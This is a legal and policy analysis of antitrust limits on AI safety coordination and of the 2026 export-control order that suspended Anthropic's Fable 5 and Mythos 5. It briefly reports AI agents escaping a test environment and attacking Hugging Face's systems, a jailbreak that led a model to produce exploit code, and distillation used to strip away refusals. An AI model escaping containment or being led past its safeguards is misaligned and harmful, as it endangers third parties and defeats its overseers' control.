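Developers could distinguish a pause from the engineers' ban, which covered simple and complicated projects alike. A pause could apply only to models with a particular fault and end when the companies had fixed it, which would help show that they had chosen the least harmful arrangement. But a court considers this only after it has accepted that the pause benefits competition.

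Developers could also describe safety as part of a product's quality. Customers cannot easily tell whether a model will delete their files or leak their data, so a common minimum standard might help them choose and increase their confidence in the market. The 1978 *Professional Engineers* opinion allows for professional rules that promote competition. The quality argument works for dangers to the customer but is much weaker for a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, where most victims would never have bought the model. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because these harms are catastrophic and fall on outsiders, but the court would have to depart from the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*.

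An agreement to delay a release is more likely to survive a legal challenge if the delay is narrow and supports genuine joint work. Suppose two developers are jointly repairing a fault that affects both their models, and each promises not to release the affected version until the repair is ready. Courts can apply the rule of reason to a restraint that is reasonably necessary to a lawful collaboration, but they would be much less likely to apply it to a general promise to slow down.

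Some antitrust experts do not want courts to weigh safety at all. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert answers to a question about AI safety cooperation, one contributor warns that other social and economic goals would soon follow, and that competition agencies lack the expertise to balance these goals against competition. A court that accepted a pause on safety grounds would have to judge how dangerous an unreleased model was, using evidence that came mostly from the companies that wanted to delay it.

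### What kept developers from acting together on distillation

Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) provides the best evidence that antitrust law deters safety cooperation. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users and block dangerous requests, but those protections do not reliably carry over to a distilled copy. If the copier then publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and train away its remaining refusals.

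Early in 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed signs of large distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told legislators in testimony quoted by Just Security that the information needed to counter these campaigns is scattered across the industry. Useful evidence could include account details, the origin of network traffic, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Meserole also testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

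Yet the forum's members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it at all, which Meserole attributed to antitrust concerns. This is unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect, because Meserole heads the body through which the companies cooperate and identified a conversation they did not have. But the forum's members would benefit from legal protection, and the Just Security article was written by people who developed a legislative proposal on the subject and support a bill now before Congress.

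However, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already working together against Chinese copying. The testimony and the report are compatible if the companies exchanged warning signs but avoided joint countermeasures. That would also have been sensible legal advice, because comparing signs of an attack resembles ordinary threat sharing, whereas a joint decision to refuse certain customers could be a boycott.

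Joint limits on release would be riskier still. If several companies have comparable models, a copier needs access to only one, so a developer that restricts its own model gains little time unless the others do the same. An agreement to do this would help preserve the American lead but would also restrict what customers can buy.

Many lawyers trace part of the uncertainty to December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy and no longer reflected how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented, and later said the decision had left millions of businesses "in the dark". The agencies opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and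 took comments until May, but had not issued new guidelines when *The “Safety” Cartel* was published.

The withdrawal probably made lawyers more cautious, but it did not create the problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2024 submission to the Commerce Department in which Anthropic had already asked for guidance on safety coordination. The guidelines were in force for all but the last weeks of that year. Their general safety zone covered only collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of a market, and it excluded agreements that are illegal per se. The leading developers together would probably have exceeded that limit. The withdrawal therefore deprived them of a useful explanation of how officials analyse collaborations, but not of any protection for joint delays.

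Rivalry also explains some of the silence. The Just Security article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal feuds may limit cooperation, although it considers antitrust a central factor. A developer that shares its evidence of distillation reveals which customers got past its defences and how it detects them, and the rival with the weakest defences gains the most. OpenAI and Anthropic confined their 2025 evaluation to released models. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may have influenced that choice, but commercial secrecy could equally explain it.

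Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that motivation mattered a good deal. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By mid-September, OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The antitrust agencies had issued no new guidance, and Congress had passed no exemption. Antitrust law evidently did not prevent these talks once the companies wanted them, though it may have limited what they discussed. The law better explains the lack of joint countermeasures, which carry substantial legal risk, than any failure to exchange technical warnings.

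### The proposal to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack might have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting progress.

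Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. The second step raises the antitrust problem. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies could limit the computing power they use for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

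He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult. He wrote that the government would not need to join the discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). This wording left it unclear what the waiver would cover. A waiver for conversations would let rivals exchange information and discuss standards, but the plan also required them to accept limits on their own development. Those limits would be the greater legal risk, and a waiver that covered them might not be narrow.

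The other executives replied quickly and briefly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said his company would also use independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did only that could keep developing its models internally, so it would not have agreed to the limits Amodei described.

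OpenAI also disagreed about the need for permission. Two days after the essay, Altman said the company would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Lehane confirmed OpenAI's work with Anthropic and Google and said the three did not need a waiver to talk about safety. Anthropic and OpenAI could both be right if they had different kinds of cooperation in mind.

Smaller competitors felt threatened. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". By October the request had apparently grown. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

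In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) put more weight on legislation and on measures Anthropic could take alone. Both avoid much of the antitrust problem because neither requires an agreement with a rival.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after the first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would reduce the value of a subscription. They seek triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

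According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. The complaint contains no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows that they meant to do it anyway.

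The weakest part of the case is the alleged agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to plead facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. The public replies specify no limit on computing power, no date and no model that anyone promised to hold back. Musk's remark that research would probably not slow is evidence against an agreement. Executives can share an opinion about the industry without committing their companies to act on it.

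*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is a useful precedent for the plaintiffs in *Buist*. A cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter asking them to restrict cheap screenings, and each could see that the others had received it. The distributors went along, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy, even without proof that they had spoken to one another. A public essay also lets every rival see what the others have read. But the distributors changed their contracts, so the plaintiffs would need to show that the AI companies changed their conduct as well. They could look for evidence of this in OpenAI's confirmed work with Anthropic and Google.

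Proving harm may be just as difficult. A subscriber would have to show that a better model would have arrived sooner without the agreement, and put a monetary value on the difference. The plaintiffs sued within a week of the essay, before a slowdown could have had much visible effect on a monthly subscription.

The Supreme Court held in 1961 that rivals do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly asking the government for a policy that restricts competition. The waiver request therefore cannot itself be the offence, although plaintiffs may still try to use it to show what the companies understood. If courts readily treat such requests as evidence of guilt, lawyers will have reason to advise companies against making them.

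The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they do not have to. If they prove an agreement to slow development, the companies' good motives may be a weak defense. The case therefore depends heavily on whether the executives made an agreement or only expressed support for an idea.

The reported rulings so far are procedural and do not indicate whether the alleged conduct broke the law. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both moves in late October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused the separation.

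### Officials who see no need for an exemption

Competition officials from both parties have resisted the request, for different reasons. Giving his personal opinion, Ferguson told an audience at Georgetown University that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Regulation can raise the cost of entering a market, and an exemption can let existing companies stop competing with each other. Together they could protect the largest developers from challenge, according to his remarks in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

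Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, the official in charge of the division, also thought the existing framework was sufficient, and promised a meeting to any leading developer that had a specific concern.

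These statements should reassure a lawyer reviewing an exchange of technical warnings. They are less helpful for a joint pause, because the word "legitimate" in Kanter's argument leaves open whether a pause qualifies. Khan's argument has a similar gap, because product law can punish a company for selling a dangerous model but does not assure a careful company that its rivals will also wait. Defenders of coordination are concerned that every developer might prefer to slow down but none wants to do so alone.

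A friendly official also cannot stop a private lawsuit, as the *Buist* plaintiffs showed within a week, and may no longer be in office when a case arises. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division left in February 2026, and the division had an acting chief in April. In July the President nominated Adam Candeub to lead it, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). By the autumn the division was under Woodward.

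Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted agency guidance or prompt answers to companies' requests for business review letters. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The published replies are few and anonymous, so they are limited evidence of what antitrust lawyers generally think. They suggest, reasonably, that official guidance may be enough for sharing data and tests, where the law is probably favourable but unclear. Guidance would be a weak basis for a joint delay, because the law may be unfavourable there.

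Some critics doubt that the companies need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for one a ruse. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues more mildly, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies could answer these critics by stating exactly what they want to do and why existing law stops them. Calls for a "narrow waiver" invite Ferguson's suspicion when they do not specify whether it covers talks, tests or development limits.

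### One company's choice of customers

A developer that restricts access on its own avoids the question of whether it agreed with rivals, but those it excludes may still complain. In April 2026, an article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argued that Project Glasswing could violate section 1. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, the article also noted that AI companies had a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting their models.

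A security company with Mythos can search its customers' software for flaws that a competitor without it might miss. Some of Anthropic's partners also have interests in other AI developers. Microsoft, for example, owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI. If partners used the project to discuss their product plans or keep their own competitors out, the arrangement would begin to resemble a boycott.

Without evidence of that kind, the section 1 claim looks weak. Anthropic has contracts with its partners, but courts ordinarily judge a contract between a supplier and a customer under the rule of reason, so the plaintiff would have to show harm to competition in a whole market, not just to the company that Anthropic turned down. Anthropic also expanded access in June, which makes it harder to argue that there was a plan to favour a closed group. A promise by partners not to use rival models, or an agreement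 that gave them a veto over new members, would strengthen the claim considerably.

If Anthropic alone chooses its customers, the relevant law is section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by exclusionary means. A company may generally choose whom to deal with, as the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). In that case, a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen ended a popular joint ticket with the fourth and refused to sell it lift tickets, even at the full retail price. The Court found that the company had given up sales to harm its rival.

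The Court narrowed this exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), placing *Aspen* at or near the outer limit of liability and warning that forced sharing can discourage companies from investing. The federal appeals court that covers California applied the exception narrowly in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), asking whether the company had ended a voluntary and profitable relationship, whether its only conceivable purpose was to sacrifice immediate profit in order to exclude competitors, and whether it already sold the product to similar customers.

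An excluded security company might satisfy the last condition, since Anthropic supplied Mythos to similar businesses. It would struggle to meet the others, because Anthropic had not previously sold Mythos to the companies it left out and preventing misuse is a conceivable reason for refusing them. The excluded company would also have to prove monopoly power, which is harder because OpenAI had released GPT-5.6, a model with similar cyber capabilities, to its own small group of trusted partners.

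The safety argument is stronger here than in a case about a joint pause. Anthropic would be explaining its refusal to sell its own product to a particular customer, whereas the engineers in 1978 wanted to prevent a whole profession from competing. But a developer would lose much of this advantage if it cut off an established customer soon after that customer launched a competing product, especially if it kept supplying other customers with the same security record.

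California has enacted its own prohibition on monopolisation, which may add to companies' legal risk. The Legal 500 expects it to provide a separate basis for enforcement from 2027. California courts might not adopt every limit that federal courts have placed on section 2.

### Articles 101 and 102 in Europe

The EU's competition rules can apply to American developers whose conduct affects the European market. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between companies, and Article 102 covers abuse of a dominant position.

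Article 101 lists limits on "technical development" as an example of a prohibited agreement, so a joint slowdown by AI developers fits its wording closely. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. AI developers would be slowing down to reduce harm, unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that would have reduced it. But the case established that companies can form a cartel by limiting technical progress, even if they don't fix prices.

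European law more explicitly allows companies to defend such an agreement. Article 101(3) permits it if they can prove that it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress, and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. The restriction must also be indispensable and leave substantial competition. Developers could argue that a short delay produces a safer and therefore better model. They would find it harder to count benefits to people who never use the model, and an agreement among all the leading developers might leave too little competition.

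Article 102 is the main concern for a company that chooses its own users. A plaintiff must first prove that the company is dominant, which would be difficult while several developers offer comparable models. If the plaintiff proves dominance, the usual test for refusal to supply comes from *Bronner* (1998), in which an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. Under that test, a refusal is unlawful only if the product is indispensable to the competitor, the refusal is likely to eliminate competition, and the dominant company has no objective justification.

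A later case makes refusal riskier for a company that has already opened its product to others. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for using apps on a car's screen. The court held that when a dominant company has developed a platform for others to use, a competitor need not show that access is indispensable. It also held that a threat to the platform's security could justify a refusal. By analogy, an excluded European company could argue that Mythos became such a platform when Anthropic opened it to many outside organisations. Anthropic could reply that it restricted access for security.

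European courts do not accept every safety justification from a dominant company. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, tried to keep rival nails out of its tools, arguing that they were dangerous. In 1991 the EU's lower court ruled that public authorities, not a dominant company, should remove products the company considers unsafe. A developer that limits misuse of its own model has a stronger defense than Hilti, which was acting against its competitors' products. The defense would be weaker if the developer used it to stop customers from running a rival's model.

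In the third quarter of 2026, the Commission also adopted new guidance on exclusionary conduct by dominant companies, which a developer with European users should check before setting its admission rules. Published criteria and a way to contest a refusal, both of which RUSI's commentary asked about, would help the developer prove that it rejected an applicant for security reasons and not because the applicant was a competitor.

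## Releasing a model to chosen users when access counts as an export

A developer may need the government's permission to serve customers even when competition law lets it choose them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The deemed-export rule already treated showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California as an export. The department now applied export law to people who typed requests into a model and read the answers without receiving a copy of the model.

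### The June letters

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted release for defenders. American and British government testers had helped red-team Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company said the US government had approved the release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

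Researchers at Amazon then found a way round the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury Secretary. Officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a senior White House official, who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

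At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, and the requirement takes effect at once, without a published draft or public comments. The letter, as quoted by Business Standard, required a licence before Anthropic exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own engineers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, and the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

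The order left Americans inside the United States free to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

Company staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June a second letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list contained more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms.

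On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic agreed in return for the lifting of controls to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

The table shows who needed a licence at each stage.

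| User | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens and permanent residents inside the United States | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence |
| Foreign employees of approved organisations | Licence for both models | Licence for Fable 5 only | No licence |
| Other foreign nationals | Licence for both models | Licence for both models | No licence, but Anthropic had agreed to limit who received Mythos 5 |

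### Two accounts of the danger

The first letter gave a legal reason for the order but few facts. It cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, made a fuller case in public, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make Fable usable as a cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and by his account the company refused because it put a consumer product ahead of safety.

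Semafor reports that officials were also concerned, apart from the jailbreak, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners they thought were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern is closer to the usual work of export control, which is largely about who receives a sensitive item and who might get it from them.

Anthropic complied but disputed nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed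 an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Anthropic's best evidence came later, when it gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. All those it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If that result is right, withdrawing Fable took little away from an attacker. But Anthropic ran the test itself and covered only the examples in the report. Someone who had found one way past the safeguards might have found a more dangerous one, and officials were deciding within a day, before two weeks of results were available.

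Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company reports that CAISI, the government's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That finding about the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with Sacks' description of the danger, but the quick repair gives some support to the officials who had asked for one.

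### Is remote use an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries.

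The law firm Mayer Brown, in an analysis on Mondaq, finds some factual basis for the second claim, given what the models could reportedly do, but knows of no precedent for using section 744.22 against every foreign person regardless of country. The regulation concerns places such as China and Russia, while the order also stopped a Canadian programmer from using Fable. The department could reply that a narrower order would not have worked because a hostile intelligence service would hide its location. That reply depends on how easily such a service could have defeated Fable's safeguards, which was the point in dispute.

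Both provisions also require an export, and it is unclear what Anthropic exported. Rozenshtein distinguishes the model's weights, its answers and access to it. The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would affect mainly foreign employees. Some answers may also count as technology, such as those in the tests on weapons knowledge. But the letter named the models, not particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the models helped to develop.

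BIS had long advised that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. It issued advisory opinions to this effect in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website after the June letters. The bureau reasoned that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS can depart from its own advice, but it would struggle to argue that everyone had always understood "export" to include remote use.

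The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments from the regulations. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology stays hidden. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

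The department would most likely answer that access alone is enough to distill a model. According to the essay, the treatment of object code defeats this argument. The comparison with object code is good but imperfect, because developers have reported large distillation campaigns against their models. Even so, the distillation argument would more easily justify a limit on mass querying than a ban on a single question from a foreign user.

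### The bill and the lawsuit

The House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS the missing power, the Remote Access Security Act, on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the Senate had still not passed it as of 17 November. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

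Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacked authority. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because only one chamber has passed the bill and legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubt. The fact that BIS itself had pushed for the bill is stronger evidence. Enacting it would probably settle whether remote access can require a licence, but it would not settle whether the model being accessed is an item the EAR cover.

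Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the directive. The company has Canadian developers who work from Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes Legion's argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud.

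*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes wider objections that were also raised in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of great economic or political importance. It also argued that the government could not rely on its emergency economic powers instead, because the statute that grants them protects the exchange of informational materials.

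The court never decided any of this. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The government can therefore use the same theory again, and an order that lasts less than three weeks will often end before a judge can rule on it.

### Rules and practice since July

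BIS did not publish its position in the Anthropic letters as a rule. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* noted in July that nothing about the episode had appeared in the Federal Register. Other developers have therefore had to work out the department's standards from press reports of private letters.

A practice of consulting the government before release has developed alongside the letters. On 26 June OpenAI gave its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. It called this a short-term step while the two sides worked on "a repeatable process for future model releases". The President's June executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary early-access framework. But taking part in such a review does not protect a developer from a later order. Government testers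 examined Fable before its release, and the letter arrived three days after the release.

Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to provide staff to work with the evaluators. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Had both sides accepted such a scale in June, they could at least have argued about the score, though they would still have had to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

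In November BIS did publish an interim final rule on remote access, but for chips. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, and that BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027.

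The rule does not require a licence each time a foreigner uses a model, but it could still affect AI services indirectly. The law firm WilmerHale warns in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that an exporter may have to consider whether a data centre's customer is training or providing models for a Chinese company. The firm also doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule, since the Remote Access Security Act has not become law. The same rule rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled the export of some model weights. The June letters remain the main evidence of how BIS might control access to models.

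### A deliberate order with accidental effects

The Commerce Department meant the June order to stop foreigners from using these models, whereas the export rules restrict a biosecurity test by accident. But some of the order's effects also look accidental. Officials had no evident reason to keep American banks from defending their systems, or to keep Anthropic's foreign engineers away from a model whose safeguards needed repair. Rozenshtein points out that barring such engineers could stop the people who would fix the problem.

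Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, go further and argue that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most engineers at the leading American developers. They base this on figures showing that as much as 70 per cent of these companies' technical staff were born abroad. But many of those people are now citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them. The share locked out was probably much smaller, though it could still include people the companies could not replace at short notice.

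The unintended effects came from using a rule made for shipments. When BIS requires a licence for a machine, the exporter holds back further shipments, but existing customers keep the machines they have. Customers of an AI service need continued access, so the same requirement interrupts work already under way. An exporter of machines also knows each buyer's name and address before shipping, whereas Anthropic had released Fable to the public and didn't need to know users' citizenship to provide the service.

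The harm to defenders from the interruption is harder to estimate. Mythos had by then found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026), which suggests the work was valuable. But these figures do not show what defenders missed during the two weeks before the second letter, when they could still use Anthropic's other models.

Supporters of the order can argue that the power worked as intended. Anthropic blocked the bypass, the department reviewed who would receive Mythos, and most users had Fable back within three weeks. Sacks had said at the start that the administration wanted the company to fix the fault and return the model to general release as soon as possible, and a Commerce Department spokesman later cited the speed of the talks as a success. Licensing can also be selective, since the second letter readmitted foreign employees of approved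 organisations. On this view, the government turned a hasty release into a restricted one, which is itself a safety measure.

This defence is fairly persuasive for Mythos. The model was unusually good at attack, it had few customers, and officials had doubts about particular recipients. Export licensing is reasonably well suited to that problem. The defence is weaker for the Fable order, because there was little public evidence of danger and the order affected everyone who used the product. The order also left other developers unsure how their own models would be treated. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to treat comparable models the same way. Some observers suspected retaliation, since Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

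BIS had a more orderly option under its existing rules. Mayer Brown suggests that it could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control under a temporary classification called 0Y521. This would take longer than sending a letter, and it would not resolve the objection that remote use is not an export. But every developer would know the threshold and could tell before launch whether its model was likely to need a licence.

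### Designing access groups in advance

A developer can't rely on winning the legal argument within 90 minutes, so it should design staged access that can continue under such an order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. This is manageable for a restricted release because the developer already approves each organisation, and the organisation can certify which of its users are citizens or permanent residents without sending anyone's passport.

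The developer should record each person's nationality and the country they work from, because the June letter covered exports to any destination as well as to any foreign person. On its wording, an American who opened Mythos in Paris might have needed a licence too.

These records can reduce the number of users who lose access. Suppose the invented company from the legal review has 40 partners with 1,000 users in total. Of these, 850 are citizens or permanent residents working in the United States, 100 are foreign nationals working there, and 50 work in the European Union. If the company has given each group separate credentials, it can suspend only the last two groups' 150 accounts. If it has one undivided list, it has to suspend all 1,000 or risk penalties. Anthropic had so few partners that it could probably have kept Mythos 5 open to many American defenders in this way.

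The company should also group users by employer, because officials did so when they restored access. They approved organisations and let each one's foreign employees regain access along with their colleagues. Before launch, the company could prepare a file on each partner, listing who ultimately owns it, what it uses the model for, how many foreign staff need access and how it secures their accounts. Ownership also matters under the chip rule, which depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The company could then give officials a proposed list on the first day. That list should include foreign partners with no troublesome ties, even though the June list contained only American institutions.

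The company should prepare a separate file for its own foreign staff that names those who maintain the safeguards, explains why the work depends on them, and attaches the technology control plan that limits what they can see. In an emergency, an ordinary licence application would be a poor substitute for negotiation. BIS took an average of 62 days to process licence applications in 2025, whereas Anthropic negotiated the return of its foreign staff's access to Mythos in two weeks.

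None of this would have kept Fable available. A company can't collect reliable proof of citizenship from hundreds of millions of people, and a user's IP address shows at best where they are. The order covered a French tourist in New York, for example, but not a US citizen in the same city. The developer could offer verified accounts to businesses that cannot tolerate an interruption, and move everyone else to an older model until the order ends. Anthropic already sends requests that Fable's classifiers block to an older model, Opus 4.8, so moving users to one needs little new engineering. Customers can also prepare by testing their products on a second model in advance.

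Foreign users face a drawback if developers can separate them from Americans. The June order caused problems for the government partly because it also cut off Americans, which gave officials a reason to end it quickly. If a developer can exclude only foreigners, the next order may cause less protest in Washington and last longer. Foreign customers can see this risk, and some companies already use it in their marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention that the Japanese developer Sakana advertises its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier ability "without the risk of export controls".

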